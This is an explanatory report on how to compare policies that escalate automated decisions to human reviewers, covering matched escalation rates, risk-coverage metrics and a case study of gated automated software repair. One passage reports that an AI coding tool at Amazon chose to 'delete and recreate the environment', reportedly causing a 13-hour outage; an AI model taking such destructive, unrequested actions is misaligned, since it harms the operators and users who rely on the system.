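A fair comparison gives every method the same number of escalations on the same cases, then counts the errors that remain. In the 1,000-case example, with 100 escalations each, escalating at random leaves 90 errors and method B leaves 55.

### An early example from comment moderation

Websites receive far more comments than moderators can read, so a fixed limit on reviews was a natural starting point there. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, had models rank comments for review, sent a fixed fraction to a simulated moderator and left the rest to the model. They repeated this at eight fractions between 0.1% and 20%. They assumed the moderator was always right, which gives

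combined accuracy = model accuracy + review fraction × review efficiency

where review efficiency is the share of reviewed comments that the model would have got wrong. Method B has an accuracy of 90%, a review fraction of 10% and an efficiency of 45%, so its combined accuracy is 94.5%.

Kivlichan and colleagues compared the common practice of sending moderators the comments most likely to be toxic with sending them the comments the model was least sure about. They measured how well the model and moderators together ranked toxic comments above harmless ones. On Wikipedia discussions, switching to the least certain comments improved this ranking more than any change of model did, at every fraction of comments sent for review that they tried.

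At high review fractions, however, sending the most toxic-looking comments caught more errors per review, probably because most of the model's mistakes were false alarms. By the formula above, it must also have given a higher combined accuracy. The alternative still scored better on the ranking measure, so which method comes out ahead can depend on the measure even when the escalation rates are equal.

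Later papers still fixed the review fraction but did not always keep the earlier range of fractions. Traub and colleagues point to two papers on large pretrained models that report one of these moderation measures at a review fraction of 0.5%. At that fraction, even a perfect choice of cases can raise accuracy by at most half a percentage point, so the result mostly reflects the model's accuracy without review.

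Other studies allow for reviewers who make mistakes. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) studied a model that predicts whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon each day. The model alone was right on 92.7% of days. When it escalated 44% of days to simulated reviewers, accuracy rose to 93.6% if the reviewers were right 95% of the time, but fell to 91.3% if they were right 90% of the time.

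### Setting the rate

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Choose escalation rates that the reviewers could actually handle, before seeing any results.
2. Set each method's threshold on validation data, meaning cases used for neither training nor testing.
3. Freeze the thresholds and run every method on the test data.
4. Report the escalation rate that each method reached there.
5. Compare the errors on the same test cases, and estimate how much of the difference could be chance.
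6. Repeat at several rates.

If analysts can review 300 of every 10,000 payments, the main comparison should be at a 3% escalation rate, with perhaps others at 2% and 5% in case payment volume or staffing changes. Choosing the rate after seeing the results would let researchers pick the one where their method does best.

Setting a threshold for a given escalation rate requires only the validation scores, not the correct answers. The validation cases must be new to the model, because a model is usually more confident about cases it trained on. When Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, set thresholds on the training data for a standard set of small photographs, the share of test images that the model decided automatically missed its target by an average of 12 percentage points.

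Even a properly set threshold won't reach exactly the intended rate. If a method escalates 34% of 1,000 test cases, the standard error is

√(0.34 × 0.66 / 1,000) = 0.015

so the true rate is uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way. If the threshold also came from only 1,000 validation cases, the test rate can easily differ from the target by 4 points. A difference of 3 points between two methods is 30 extra reviews. Even if those reviews catch errors no more often than chance, at one in ten, they remove three errors, which may be as large as the difference the test was meant to detect.

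*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) measures how far each method's coverage falls short of its target, ignoring shortfalls within a tolerance. The largest tolerance it uses, 10 percentage points, is much too loose for comparing escalation policies, because a method meant to escalate 10% of cases could escalate 20% and still show no shortfall.

Researchers can avoid mismatched rates by ranking the test cases by score and escalating exactly the 100 lowest. This is the better way to compare scores, but it doesn't test a policy as a company would run it, because a live system has to decide about each payment before seeing the rest of the day's payments.

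### Breaking ties

Matching escalation rates exactly requires a rule for ties. Suppose a language model gives a confidence of 95% on 700 of 1,000 cases and a lower one on 60. A budget of 100 escalations covers those 60 and 40 of the 700. If 70 of the 700 are errors, choosing 40 at random catches 4 errors on average. A program that takes tied cases in file order could catch 40 if the file lists the wrong answers first.

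*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) ranks 26,710 language-model judgments for human review and compares methods at seven budgets between 1% and 20%, rounding each down to a whole number of reviews. When cases tie, it picks among them at random. Two of its rankings give every case the same chance of review up to a certain budget, so the two can differ only at larger budgets.

### Could the difference be chance?

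Two methods tested on the same cases often leave many of the same errors. Suppose method D, like B, escalates 100 of the 1,000 cases, but leaves 65 errors where B leaves 55. Both methods leave 50 of the same errors, so B leaves 5 that D catches, and D leaves 15 that B catches.

Because both methods ran on the same cases, the 50 errors they share cancel out, and the difference of 10 errors is uncertain by only about 9 either way. B is therefore probably better, though perhaps by very little. If the methods had been tested on separate sets of 1,000 cases, the uncertainty would be about 21 either way, and we couldn't say which was better.

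A paired bootstrap estimates this uncertainty without a formula. It draws a random sample of 1,000 cases from the test set, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference between the two methods on that sample. After several thousand samples, the middle 95% of the differences gives the interval. Exact matching requires ranking the cases again in each sample so that both methods still escalate 100 cases.

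Resampling should keep similar cases together. Yu and colleagues resample whole years, because neighbouring days on a river have similar weather and the model tends to get them right or wrong together. Treating every day as independent would make the interval too narrow.

*Routing Beyond Task Categories* locked its policies before collecting answers to 144 new questions. The policy that could defer to a stronger model beat a random mixture of two models by 1.35 percentage points, but the paired interval ran from −0.14 to 3.47, so the test was too small to settle which was better. In the paper's earlier pilot, two policies sent all 120 questions to the same model. Because the policies never disagreed, the bootstrap gave an interval of zero width, which is not evidence of certainty.

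### Comparing with random and perfect selection

An error count means more next to the best and worst results that a reasonable method could get. Suppose a system makes E errors on N cases and escalates k of them to perfect reviewers. Then

errors left by random selection = E × (1 − k/N)

errors left by perfect selection = E − k, or zero if k is larger than E

In the 1,000-case example, Method B catches 35 more errors than random selection would, while perfect selection would catch 90 more. Method B therefore achieves 35/90, or 39%, of the possible gain. A method falls below 0% when it catches fewer errors than random selection would, which can happen if its confidence scores are higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

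Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, apply the same idea to all escalation rates together. They plot the remaining errors against the share of cases escalated. Their prediction rejection ratio is the area between the line for random escalation and the method's curve, divided by the area between that line and the curve for perfect escalation.

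Perfect selection is usually impossible, so B's 39% doesn't mean that a better score could catch the other 61%. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) examines why real systems fall short of it. Some outcomes can't be predicted from the available information. If 30% of a group of identical-looking cases are errors, no score can separate them from the others. The rest of the shortfall comes from limited models, poor ranking, small samples and changes in the data.

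Calibrating the score hardly affects a comparison at equal escalation rates because, as Rabanser and Papernot point out, the usual calibration methods rarely change how the score ranks the cases.

### Comparing whole curves

A risk-coverage curve plots a method's selective error rate at every level of coverage. B's curve, for example, has a selective error rate of 6.1% at 90% coverage. If one method's curve is lower everywhere, that method is better at any escalation rate a team might choose.

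The area under this curve, called AURC, is the average selective error rate over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the expected selective error rate if the coverage is chosen at random.

Ding and colleagues recommended AURC because it can compare models of different accuracy. When they deliberately made an image classifier worse, its AUROC improved but its AURC worsened, as it should. But all the extra errors in that test were among the least confident answers, so the test couldn't reveal a weakness in how AURC treats errors among the most confident ones.

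AURC's weakness is the large weight it gives to a few confident mistakes. Suppose a system is tested on 1,000 cases. If it automates only its ten most confident decisions and one is wrong, its selective error rate is 10%, even though this is only one error in 1,000 cases. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) derives the weight of each case as −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of cases with the same or lower confidence. With 1,000 cases, the finite-sample version gives an error on the most confident case about 11 times the weight of an error on a case of middling confidence.

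Traub and colleagues replace the selective error rate with the undetected error rate, which divides by all cases. The area under the resulting curve is the AUGRC. An error on the most confident case then has only twice the weight of one in the middle. For right-or-wrong decisions,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

where a is the model's accuracy without escalation. AUROC is the ranking measure introduced earlier, often called failure AUROC in this literature. With an accuracy of 0.9 and an AUROC of 0.8, the result is

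0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 + ½ × 0.1² = 0.018 + 0.005 = 0.023

On average over all escalation rates, 2.3% of cases are errors that nobody reviews. Escalating cases at random would give 5%, and escalating all the errors first would give 0.5%, so this score achieves 60% of the possible improvement over random. When each decision is either right or wrong, that share always equals 2 × AUROC − 1.

The formula also has an interpretation in terms of pairs. If we draw two cases at random, the chance that both are errors is 1%, and the chance that one is an error and ranks above a correct decision is 3.6%. AUGRC is half the sum. (Traub and colleagues describe it as the whole sum, but their formula includes the half.)

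Switching from AURC to AUGRC can change which methods rank highest. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets using both metrics, and the top three differed on five. They averaged the rankings over 500 resamples of the test data, so chance is an unlikely explanation. On one dataset, AURC gave a better score to a method that was less accurate and worse at ranking its errors. The other method had made a few very confident mistakes on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled.

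However, *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) points out that when two scores come from the same model, AUGRC always ranks them in the same order as AUROC, because accuracy is the same for both. Reporting both measures as independent evidence would count one result twice.

### When the winner depends on the rate

Risk-coverage curves often cross, because a score can be good at finding a few obvious errors and useless for the rest. Suppose method E detects corrupted files. Its first 50 escalations catch 40 of the 100 errors, but it ranks the other 950 cases at random. Method F only roughly separates difficult cases from easy ones. Its first 400 escalations contain all 100 errors, evenly spread.

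| Cases escalated | Errors caught by E | Errors caught by F |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 43 | 25 |
| 200 | 49 | 50 |
| 400 | 62 | 100 |

F has a better AUGRC than E (2.0% against 3.25%), but a team that can review only 50 cases should use E. AUGRC gives equal weight to every escalation rate from 0% to 100%, and at half of those rates people would review most of the cases.

In real comparisons, too, the best method depends on the escalation rate. In the river study, one method was cheapest when reviewers checked 5–10% of days, another at 15–20% and a third at 30–50%. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), which studies software that labels each pixel of an image, reports that one rule for choosing pixels removed the most errors at budgets of 5–10% and another at 20–30%. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a method that had a good area under the curve because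 it did well with 30–50% of cases escalated, even though it did worse at 20%, the rate that mattered.

Some researchers calculate the area over only part of the range. Both *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) and *ReDAct* (2026), a paper on deferral by AI agents, calculate Malinin and Gales's ratio only up to 50% of cases. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for the same purpose. Even a 50% limit is far too high for a fraud team with time to review only 3% of payments, which should look only at the curve between perhaps 1% and 5%.

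An area based on error counts also treats all errors alike. Yu and colleagues assumed that missing a dangerously warm day did as much harm as 100 reviews, and a false alarm as much as 3. Their learned risk estimate ranked errors slightly better than plain confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869, but using it led to a higher loss, 0.567 per day against 0.416 for the confidence rule. When some errors are much worse than others, a method has to find the serious ones, and AUROC doesn't measure how well it does so.

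Comparing methods at the same rate also doesn't show why one did better. At a 10% budget, the best method in the segmentation paper removed 43.2% of errors and a simpler one removed 14.7%. The two differed in how they measured uncertainty and how they chose pixels. Changing only the rule for choosing pixels raised the simpler method's figure to 38.6%, so most of the gap came from that rule.

### Systems that can't be set to a chosen rate

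Some systems output only a decision on whether to escalate, with no score. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) examines a flag of this kind, based on whether a language model's uncertainty moved in a single direction as it reasoned. The flag accepted 221 of 300 answers (73.7% coverage), but it doesn't rank the other 79 by how doubtful they are.

The fairest comparison sets the adjustable method to accept 221 answers, the same number as the flag. An area under the curve is harder to interpret because it also depends on coverages the flag cannot reach. An earlier paper had reported such an area without stating its range, so the reproduction calculated it both over the full curve and up to 73.7% coverage. Over both ranges, a simple uncertainty score beat a count of the steps at which uncertainty moved the wrong way in six combinations of model and dataset, though two others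 were exceptions.

A team can get other escalation rates from a yes-or-no system by choosing some cases at random. If B gave only a flag, the team could review a random 50 of the 100 flagged cases and catch 22.5 errors on average. To review more than 100, it could add random unflagged cases. On a chart of errors left against cases escalated, the average results of each such mixture lie on a straight line between two points. The line shows what the team could achieve with the flag as it is, but may understate what the vendor could achieve by releasing the underlying score.

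Models that learn to predict and reject together may need complete retraining for each new rate, according to Hendrickx and colleagues. Researchers can then test only a few rates, so they should choose the ones that matter in practice. Retraining doesn't guarantee the right rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained their network separately for each target rate, and it still missed by 3.6 percentage points on average until they reset the threshold on validation data. Rival methods should get the same amount of tuning at each rate, or the results will partly reflect differences in tuning.

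### Caps and error targets

A team may have time for 300 reviews but only 200 cases worth reviewing. An exact match requires every method to escalate 300 cases, including at least 100 that aren't worth reviewing, while a cap of 300 lets a method stop at 200.

Yu and colleagues used exact escalation rates, and some of their cost curves rose as reviews increased. They prove that when the rate is only capped and the savings from review are known, the lowest possible cost never rises as the cap increases, because the extra reviews are optional.

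Both comparisons are useful because an exact match tests how well the methods rank cases down to a given depth, while a cap tests complete policies, including the decision to stop. A method that underestimates its own errors may stop after 50 reviews, which an exact match would hide by making it continue. Under a cap, researchers should report the number of reviews each method used as well as the cost, so that readers don't mistake unused reviews for better performance.

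Methods can also be compared by how many reviews they need at a fixed error rate. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting when language models will fail, reports the share of cases a system can accept while keeping the error rate among those cases below 5%, 10% or 20%. This comparison suits a company with a contractual or legal limit on errors.

Error targets are harder to match than escalation rates. If a method has only two settings, with error rates of 2% and 4%, it must use the 2% setting to meet a 3% target, and will escalate more cases than a 3% error rate would require. *READY or Not* (2026) accounts for this by finding the smallest amount of review each policy needs to meet the target. Error rates are also noisier than escalation rates, because a test set contains far fewer errors than cases.

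### Matching adaptive policies

An adaptive policy can escalate as often as a fixed one on average but distribute its escalations very differently across categories of cases, or strata. To measure the effect of this difference, researchers can add a third policy that uses the fixed policy's score but escalates as many cases in each stratum as the adaptive policy does.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 cases are severe and 800 are routine, with errors on 10% of each. An error on a severe case adds 10 units of loss, and an error on a routine case adds 1. Every policy escalates 100 cases.

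| | Severe cases escalated | Routine cases escalated | Severe errors left | Routine errors left | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 20 | 80 | 11 | 44 | 154 |
| Fixed policy's score, matched within strata | 60 | 40 | 7 | 56 | 126 |
| Adaptive policy | 60 | 40 | 6 | 54 | 114 |

The adaptive policy leaves 60 errors, compared with 55 for the fixed policy, but its loss is 40 units lower. Moving reviews to severe cases accounts for 28 of those units, and the fixed policy could do the same with two thresholds. Only the other 12 come from better choices of which cases to review within each category. A reader who compared only the first and last rows would attribute all 40 units to the adaptive policy's score.

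Matching within strata needs more data. With only 200 severe cases, an escalation rate of 30% is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way. A few broad strata, chosen before the test, are therefore better than many narrow ones.

For policies that respond to workload, the strata should be based on the rate of incoming cases, such as quiet and busy hours, and not on the length of the review queue, which depends on the policy itself. A policy that escalates many cases in the morning has a long queue by noon, so its "busy" periods would contain different cases from the other policy's. The comparison should also run both policies on the same sequence of arrivals and report their waiting times, since two policies with the same average escalation rate can cause very different delays. Equal numbers of escalations may not mean equal work, because some cases take a reviewer much longer than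 others.

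## What did a matched comparison show for automated repair of a software system?

Dai and colleagues compared two automated software repair systems that differed only in their gates, one fixed and one adaptive. Matching the escalation rates more than doubled the adaptive gate's measured advantage, because the fixed gate had been escalating more cases, which hid part of the difference. But they matched the rates at only one level, and other figures in the paper suggest that the ranking of methods may change when engineers can take fewer cases.

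Asking a human matters in automated repair because a wrong repair can do more harm than the original fault. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, described a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025, after engineers let an AI coding tool make changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blames misconfigured access permissions, not AI, and says the event affected one service in one region. The company has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

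### The test

Dai and colleagues used Train Ticket, a train-booking application with 41 small services that call one another. *RESTberus* (2026), a study of software testing tools, describes it as the de facto standard for large applications of this kind. Chaos Mesh, a fault-injection tool, caused 11 types of fault, such as an overloaded processor, lost network packets or a wrong clock, each in a single service. The repair system could choose from 12 repairs, of which four to six suited any given fault. It could also escalate, wait for more evidence or do nothing.

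Each repair ran in its own copy of the application, so one attempt couldn't affect the next. A repair succeeded if the application's measurements returned to normal within 60 seconds. Repairs that failed or made things worse were labeled false, and partial fixes had a third label. The experiment produced 8,320 decision records from 1,664 faults. About 1,248 of the records were for testing.

### Three risk checks and a gate

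Before it runs a repair, the system estimates three risks:

- how far the effects would spread, based on how the services depend on one another and on which of them showed trouble within 60 seconds of past repairs;
- whether the repair can be undone, based on how often past attempts to reverse it succeeded in time;
- how unsure the model is, based on how much five separately trained predictors disagree about the outcome.

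Each risk has its own limit, and the system rejects a repair that exceeds any of them. In the paper's example, restarting a database and clearing a cache might both have a 70% chance of success, so a threshold on that chance alone would treat them alike. But the restart scores 0.70 for spread and 0.25 for reversibility, while clearing the cache scores 0.10 and 0.98.

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, instead combine a repair's spread and reversibility into one number. Under their formula, a repair that affects more services than any alternative still passes if it is easy enough to undo, though it could fail a separate limit on spread.

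The system ranks the repairs that pass the risk checks by how well they worked in similar past incidents and by a value learned from the whole log. The adaptive gate then calculates a threshold between 0 and 1 from the engineers' current on-call load, the service's importance to the business, the severity of the incident, confidence in the diagnosis and how central the service is. The system runs the best repair only if its value is above this threshold. The threshold rises when the diagnosis is doubtful or the service is critical, and falls when engineers are busy. The fixed gate uses the same risk checks and ranking, but its threshold is constant.

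For example, a network fault cut off the payment service. The diagnosis had a confidence of 0.72, and the service was highly critical. The top-ranked repair, a restart, could have corrupted payments in progress and disrupted six other services. The system rejected it because its irreversibility score of 0.59 was above the limit of 0.55. The next choice, draining the service's connections, passed all three checks. Its value exceeded the gate's threshold of 0.38, so the system ran it, and the incident was over in 52 seconds. According to Dai and colleagues, the fixed gate would have escalated this case.

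### The results at different rates and at the same rate

The paper compares these gates with several other methods. One follows a runbook (a list of standard repairs), always running the top repair for the diagnosed fault and never escalating. Three others learned from the same log as the full system. Two of them, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and a simpler constrained policy, each limit one overall measure of risk. The third, conservative Q-learning (CQL), has no safety limit but avoids repairs that are rare in the log.

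| | Escalated, own rate | False-repair rate | Escalated, matched | False-repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runbook | 0% | 0.183 | – | – |
| Simpler constrained policy | 22.1% | 0.142 | 33.8% | 0.145 |
| CPO | 28.4% | 0.132 | 34.3% | 0.138 |
| Adaptive gate | 36.5% | 0.112 | 34.5% | 0.114 |
| Fixed gate | 43.8% | 0.124 | 34.6% | 0.141 |
| CQL | 49.5% | 0.138 | 34.0% | 0.148 |

When each gate escalates at its own rate, the fixed gate escalates more often, and the adaptive gate's false-repair rate is 10% lower. To match the escalation rates, Dai and colleagues tuned each method's threshold on validation data until it escalated about 34% of cases, then ran it on the test data. Without the fixed gate's extra escalations, the difference in false-repair rates grew from 0.012 to 0.027, and the adaptive gate's rate was 19% lower.

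The abstract instead reports a 39% reduction for the adaptive gate compared with a runbook that never escalates to a human. Compared with CPO, the best of the other methods at the matched rate, the reduction is 17%.

The 17% figure may slightly overstate the adaptive gate's advantage, because CPO's false-repair rate rose from 0.132 to 0.138 when it had to escalate more. A team that can review 34% of cases could leave CPO escalating 28.4%, and the adaptive gate's false-repair rate would then be 14% lower than CPO's.

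Chance could account for some of the difference between the gates. The paper's error bars come from five training runs, so they don't necessarily show how much the results would change with different incidents. If the gates had been tested on separate sets of 1,248 records each, the difference of 0.027 would be uncertain by about 0.026 either way. Both gates were tested on the same records, which reduces that uncertainty, but the test set has about five records per fault and similar records tend to fail together, which increases it. The adaptive gate is probably better at this escalation rate, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

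### How much of the 39% comes from asking

The answer depends on what the false-repair rate divides by, which the paper never states outright. Its formulas average false repairs over all decisions, which would make the rate an undetected error rate. A runbook that escalated a random 36.5% of cases would then have a false-repair rate of

0.183 × (1 − 0.365) = 0.116

The full system's rate is 0.112. On this reading, the 39% reduction comes almost entirely from handing a third of the cases to humans, rather than from choosing those cases well.

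If the denominator of the rate includes only executed repairs, it is a selective error rate. Random escalation would leave it at 0.183, so the reduction to 0.112 would reflect skill in choosing when to act.

The rise in two rivals' false-repair rates is evidence for the second reading. The simpler constrained policy's escalation rate rose from 22.1% to 33.8%, and its false-repair rate rose slightly, from 0.142 to 0.145. Moving cases from the system to engineers cannot increase the number of false repairs, so a rate over all decisions should have fallen, but a selective error rate, which excludes escalated cases, can rise. However, retuning may also have changed which repairs the policy chose, and both rivals' increases are within the variation between training runs.

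The comparison of the two gates holds on either reading, because at equal escalation rates they leave almost the same number of cases to the system. That reason doesn't apply to the 39% figure, which may therefore depend on the reading.

### Would the ranking hold at other rates?

Dai and colleagues matched the methods at only one escalation rate, about 34%, but another of their experiments allows a rough check at other rates. They trained the full system under different limits on false repairs. With a limit of 0.20, it escalated 18.4% of cases and had a false-repair rate of 0.162. With the standard limit of 0.10, it escalated 36.5% and had a false-repair rate of 0.112. With a limit of 0.05, it escalated 48.2% and had a false-repair rate of 0.078.

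Drawing straight lines between these points gives an estimate of how the full system would perform if it escalated as often as each rival method. The paper doesn't include this calculation.

| Escalation rate | Rival | Rival's false-repair rate | Full system, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.1% | Simpler constrained policy | 0.142 | 0.152 |
| 28.4% | CPO | 0.132 | 0.134 |
| 43.8% | Fixed gate | 0.124 | 0.091 |

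The full system does much better than the fixed gate at 43.8%, about as well as CPO at 28.4%, and worse than the simpler policy at 22.1%, so the curves may cross somewhere below 34%. At the two lower points, its estimated success rate is almost the same as the other method's (0.778 against 0.776 for CPO, and 0.772 against 0.771 for the simpler policy), so it doesn't offset its extra false repairs by fixing more incidents.

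The estimate is less reliable because changing the limit changes the system's training as well as its gate. When Dai and colleagues changed only the threshold in the matched test, the full system had a false-repair rate of 0.114 at 34.5%, where the straight line predicts 0.118. If the line is too high by a similar amount at 28.4%, the full system would be slightly ahead of CPO. An error of that size wouldn't explain the gap of 0.010 at 22.1%, though that gap isn't much larger than the variation between training runs. Dai and colleagues also tried a limit of 0.15, which probably falls in this range, but published no figures for it.

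Low escalation rates matter because engineers can handle only a few incidents per shift. According to Google's *Being On-Call*, an incident takes six hours of work on average, including follow-up, so an engineer should get at most two in a 12-hour shift. If every escalation took that long, a system that escalates 36.5% of faults could handle only five or six faults per shift, and one that escalates 22.1% could handle nine. A team with more faults than that would need a lower escalation rate, where the simpler policy may be as good or better.

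The same lines show that a team that cares more about reaching a given level of safety would escalate fewer cases with the adaptive gate. The fixed gate needed to escalate 43.8% of cases to reach a false-repair rate of 0.124. The adaptive gate would reach that rate by escalating about 32%, roughly a quarter fewer.

The experiment also shows that the limit on false repairs isn't strict, although the paper calls it a hard requirement. The system exceeded a limit of 0.10, reaching 0.112, and exceeded a limit of 0.05 by more, reaching 0.078. The paper acknowledges that its argument for the limit isn't a formal guarantee. The argument assumes, among other things, that the log covers the situations the system will meet.

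### Incidents that engineers fixed

The success rate has a similar problem because it counts incidents that engineers resolved after an escalation as well as those the system resolved alone. By this measure, the full system succeeded in 78.6% of cases and the runbook in 76.1%.

The paper doesn't state how often its engineers succeed, but we can work out how often they would have to succeed for the full system to have no advantage over a runbook that escalates at random. With random escalation, the combined success rate moves in a straight line from the system's own rate to the expert's as more cases are escalated. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) uses this line as its random baseline. A runbook that passed a random 36.5% of cases to engineers would match the full system's 78.6% if they resolved 83% of those cases. If they resolved more, the runbook would do better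 than the full system.

At the matched escalation rate, the adaptive gate succeeded in 78.4% of cases and the fixed gate in 76.8%. This comparison is more informative than one at different rates because both gates had about the same amount of help from engineers, although one may have sent them easier cases.

Cai and colleagues appear to count human help in the opposite way from Dai and colleagues. They tested their repair system on a simulated social network. A trial counted as a recovery only if the application was healthy within five minutes. As the share of repairs sent to human review rose from 5% to 80%, recovery fell from 94% to 65%. In the experiments of Dai and colleagues, success rose from 76.8% to 80.3% as escalation rose from 18.4% to 48.2%. A reader comparing these success rates would draw opposite conclusions from the two papers about whether asking helps.

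The main comparison by Cai and colleagues also doesn't match escalation rates, since their system sent 35% of repairs to people and every rival sent none. Their system damaged 5.2% of previously healthy services, compared with 14.2% for a version that chose from the same list of repairs without any safety checks. When they loosened the rule for escalating repairs so that only 5% went to people, the harm rate was 12%. The two measures of harm may not be identical, but this suggests that much of the safety gain depended on human review. The gain in recovery did not depend on it, since the recovery rate was 94% with the looser rule and 78% for the unchecked version.

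The recovery times reported by Dai and colleagues depend on engineers working very fast. The average was 126 with the adaptive gate and 138 with the runbook, presumably in seconds, since the paper times its example in seconds. Even if every automatic repair were instant, an average of 126 seconds would leave less than six minutes for each escalated incident. Google typically allows engineers five minutes just to respond to incidents in its most urgent services, and 30 minutes for others. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes network repairs at Microsoft Azure that took people hours. If engineers took this long, the runbook would have the shortest average because it never waits for a person.

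### What happens when the engineers are busy

The adaptive gate escalates much less as on-call load rises, on a scale where higher numbers mean busier engineers.

| On-call load | Adaptive gate | Fixed gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27.8% | 37.1% |
| 0.8 | 2.8% | 7.2% |

Dai and colleagues write that the fixed gate barely scales down, but its escalation rate falls by 81% between these two loads, compared with 90% for the adaptive gate. The rest of the system also receives the load as an input, which may explain the fixed gate's drop. The comparison therefore does not test a policy that ignores workload, and the results for such a policy might be quite different.

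At a load of 0.8, the adaptive gate leaves more than 97% of cases to the system. This is the loss of protection during a surge discussed earlier, and the paper doesn't report a false-repair rate for busy periods. Among the methods in the study that escalated less than 4% of cases overall, the lowest false-repair rate was 0.180. The full system may do better because it still applies its three risk checks. But when no repair passes them, it can wait instead of escalating, and the paper doesn't report how often it waits. So some of the drop in escalations could come from faults that nobody is repairing.

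The matched test doesn't show whether the adaptive gate is safer in busy periods either, because it equalises only the average escalation rate. Both gates escalated about 34% of cases overall, but the paper doesn't give their rates at each load in that test. The adaptive gate could have made most of its escalations in quiet periods and gained its whole advantage there. Comparing the gates separately in quiet and busy periods would show whether it did.

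The gate's training gives further reason for doubt. According to the paper, the training data treated each false repair in the log as a reason to escalate and each successful one as a reason to act. These labels don't reflect the engineers' time or whether an engineer would have done better. So, other things being equal, the gate can learn to escalate less at high load only if logged repairs failed less often at high load.

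The log came from simulated engineers, who escalated more often when load was high and the diagnosis was uncertain. That is odd, because the gate is meant to escalate less when engineers are busy. It also means the log has the fewest repair outcomes for doubtful cases in busy periods, since an escalated case doesn't show what the automated repair would have done. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that a model trained only on observed outcomes has to extrapolate to the other cases, and may do so wrongly. Here the model has to extrapolate most in busy periods, when the gate leaves nearly everything to the system.

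In a real system, load and danger also tend to rise together. *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems* (2022) describes how a single failure at Huawei Cloud can spread through dependent services and cause thousands of alerts an hour. AWS says that during a large outage in October 2025, its own automation left a database service's address records in a state that operators had to correct by hand. A gate that stopped asking during such an event would rely on the automation when it was least reliable. The test by Dai and colleagues couldn't reproduce this, because each fault affected one service and each repair ran in a separate copy of the application.

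The matched comparison also doesn't measure the benefit of the gate's use of criticality, because the false-repair rate counts a false repair on the payment service the same as one on a minor service. If the adaptive gate moves reviews towards critical services, the comparison could understate its value.

### How realistic the faults were

Chaos Mesh supplied all 11 types of fault. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) object to tests built this way because such tools create symptoms, like dropped packets or a starved processor, without an underlying defect. The only true repair is then to stop the tool. Real incidents often have a defect that someone must find and fix, and a repair that clears the symptoms for 60 seconds may leave that defect in place.

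Dai and colleagues describe their faults as aligned with *RCAEval* (Pham, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an existing benchmark for testing diagnosis methods. Each list has 11 types of fault, but they share only six. The other five in *RCAEval* are programming errors, such as a missing function call. Restarting a service or redirecting its traffic rarely fixes a programming error, so including these types would probably have left more cases that needed an engineer.

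Their main results also seem to assume a correct diagnosis. When they replaced the true cause with a random one in a separate test, the full system's false-repair rate rose from 0.112 to 0.128 with 10% wrong diagnoses and to 0.151 with 30%. Diagnoses can be wrong much more often than that. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created 1,430 harder failures in the same train-booking application, and the best of 11 diagnosis methods ranked the true cause first in only 37% of them.

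When 10% of diagnoses were wrong, CPO's false-repair rate rose to 0.155, and the full system's lead over it grew from 0.020 to 0.027. Dai and colleagues credit the risk checks, which still reject dangerous repairs when the diagnosis is wrong. But they explain that unfamiliar faults make the system less certain and cause it to escalate, so it may have escalated more often in this test. The paper doesn't report the escalation rates.

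## How can one tell whether the human improved the decision?

A reviewer improves a decision when the system alone would have got it wrong and the reviewer gets it right. Reviewers also get some cases wrong that the system would have got right, so their contribution is the number of decisions they correct minus the number they spoil. Most of the comparisons so far left out the spoiled decisions by assuming that reviewers never make mistakes.

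Dropping that assumption can change which method performs best, even at equal escalation rates, because two methods may send reviewers different cases. In the 1,000-case example, methods B and D both escalate 100 cases. B selects better because its cases include more of the system's errors. But suppose B escalates blurred documents that people can't read either, and D escalates documents that only the system has trouble with. A third method, G, escalates 100 easy cases.

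| | System's errors on the 100 escalated cases | Reviewers' errors on them | Errors among the 900 automated cases | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 45 | 30 | 55 | 85 |
| D | 35 | 8 | 65 | 73 |
| G | 4 | 5 | 96 | 101 |

D finishes with 12 fewer errors than B because each of its reviews helps more. A reviewer's accuracy is a poor measure of how much the review helped. Under G, reviewers are right 95% of the time, the highest rate of the three, yet they leave one more error than the system would have made alone.

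Employers can also misjudge reviewers when a system chooses which cases each one sees. Alves and colleagues warn that if a system sends the hardest cases to the most skilled fraud analyst, that analyst's measured performance will drop. They suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases and judging the analysts on those.

The retina photographs described earlier are an example of uneven difficulty. The algorithm was more accurate than doctors on average, but Raghu and colleagues found that doctors were less likely than the algorithm to err on about 5% of the photographs. They measured how hard each photograph was for doctors by counting the individual diagnoses that disagreed with one that several doctors had reached after discussion.

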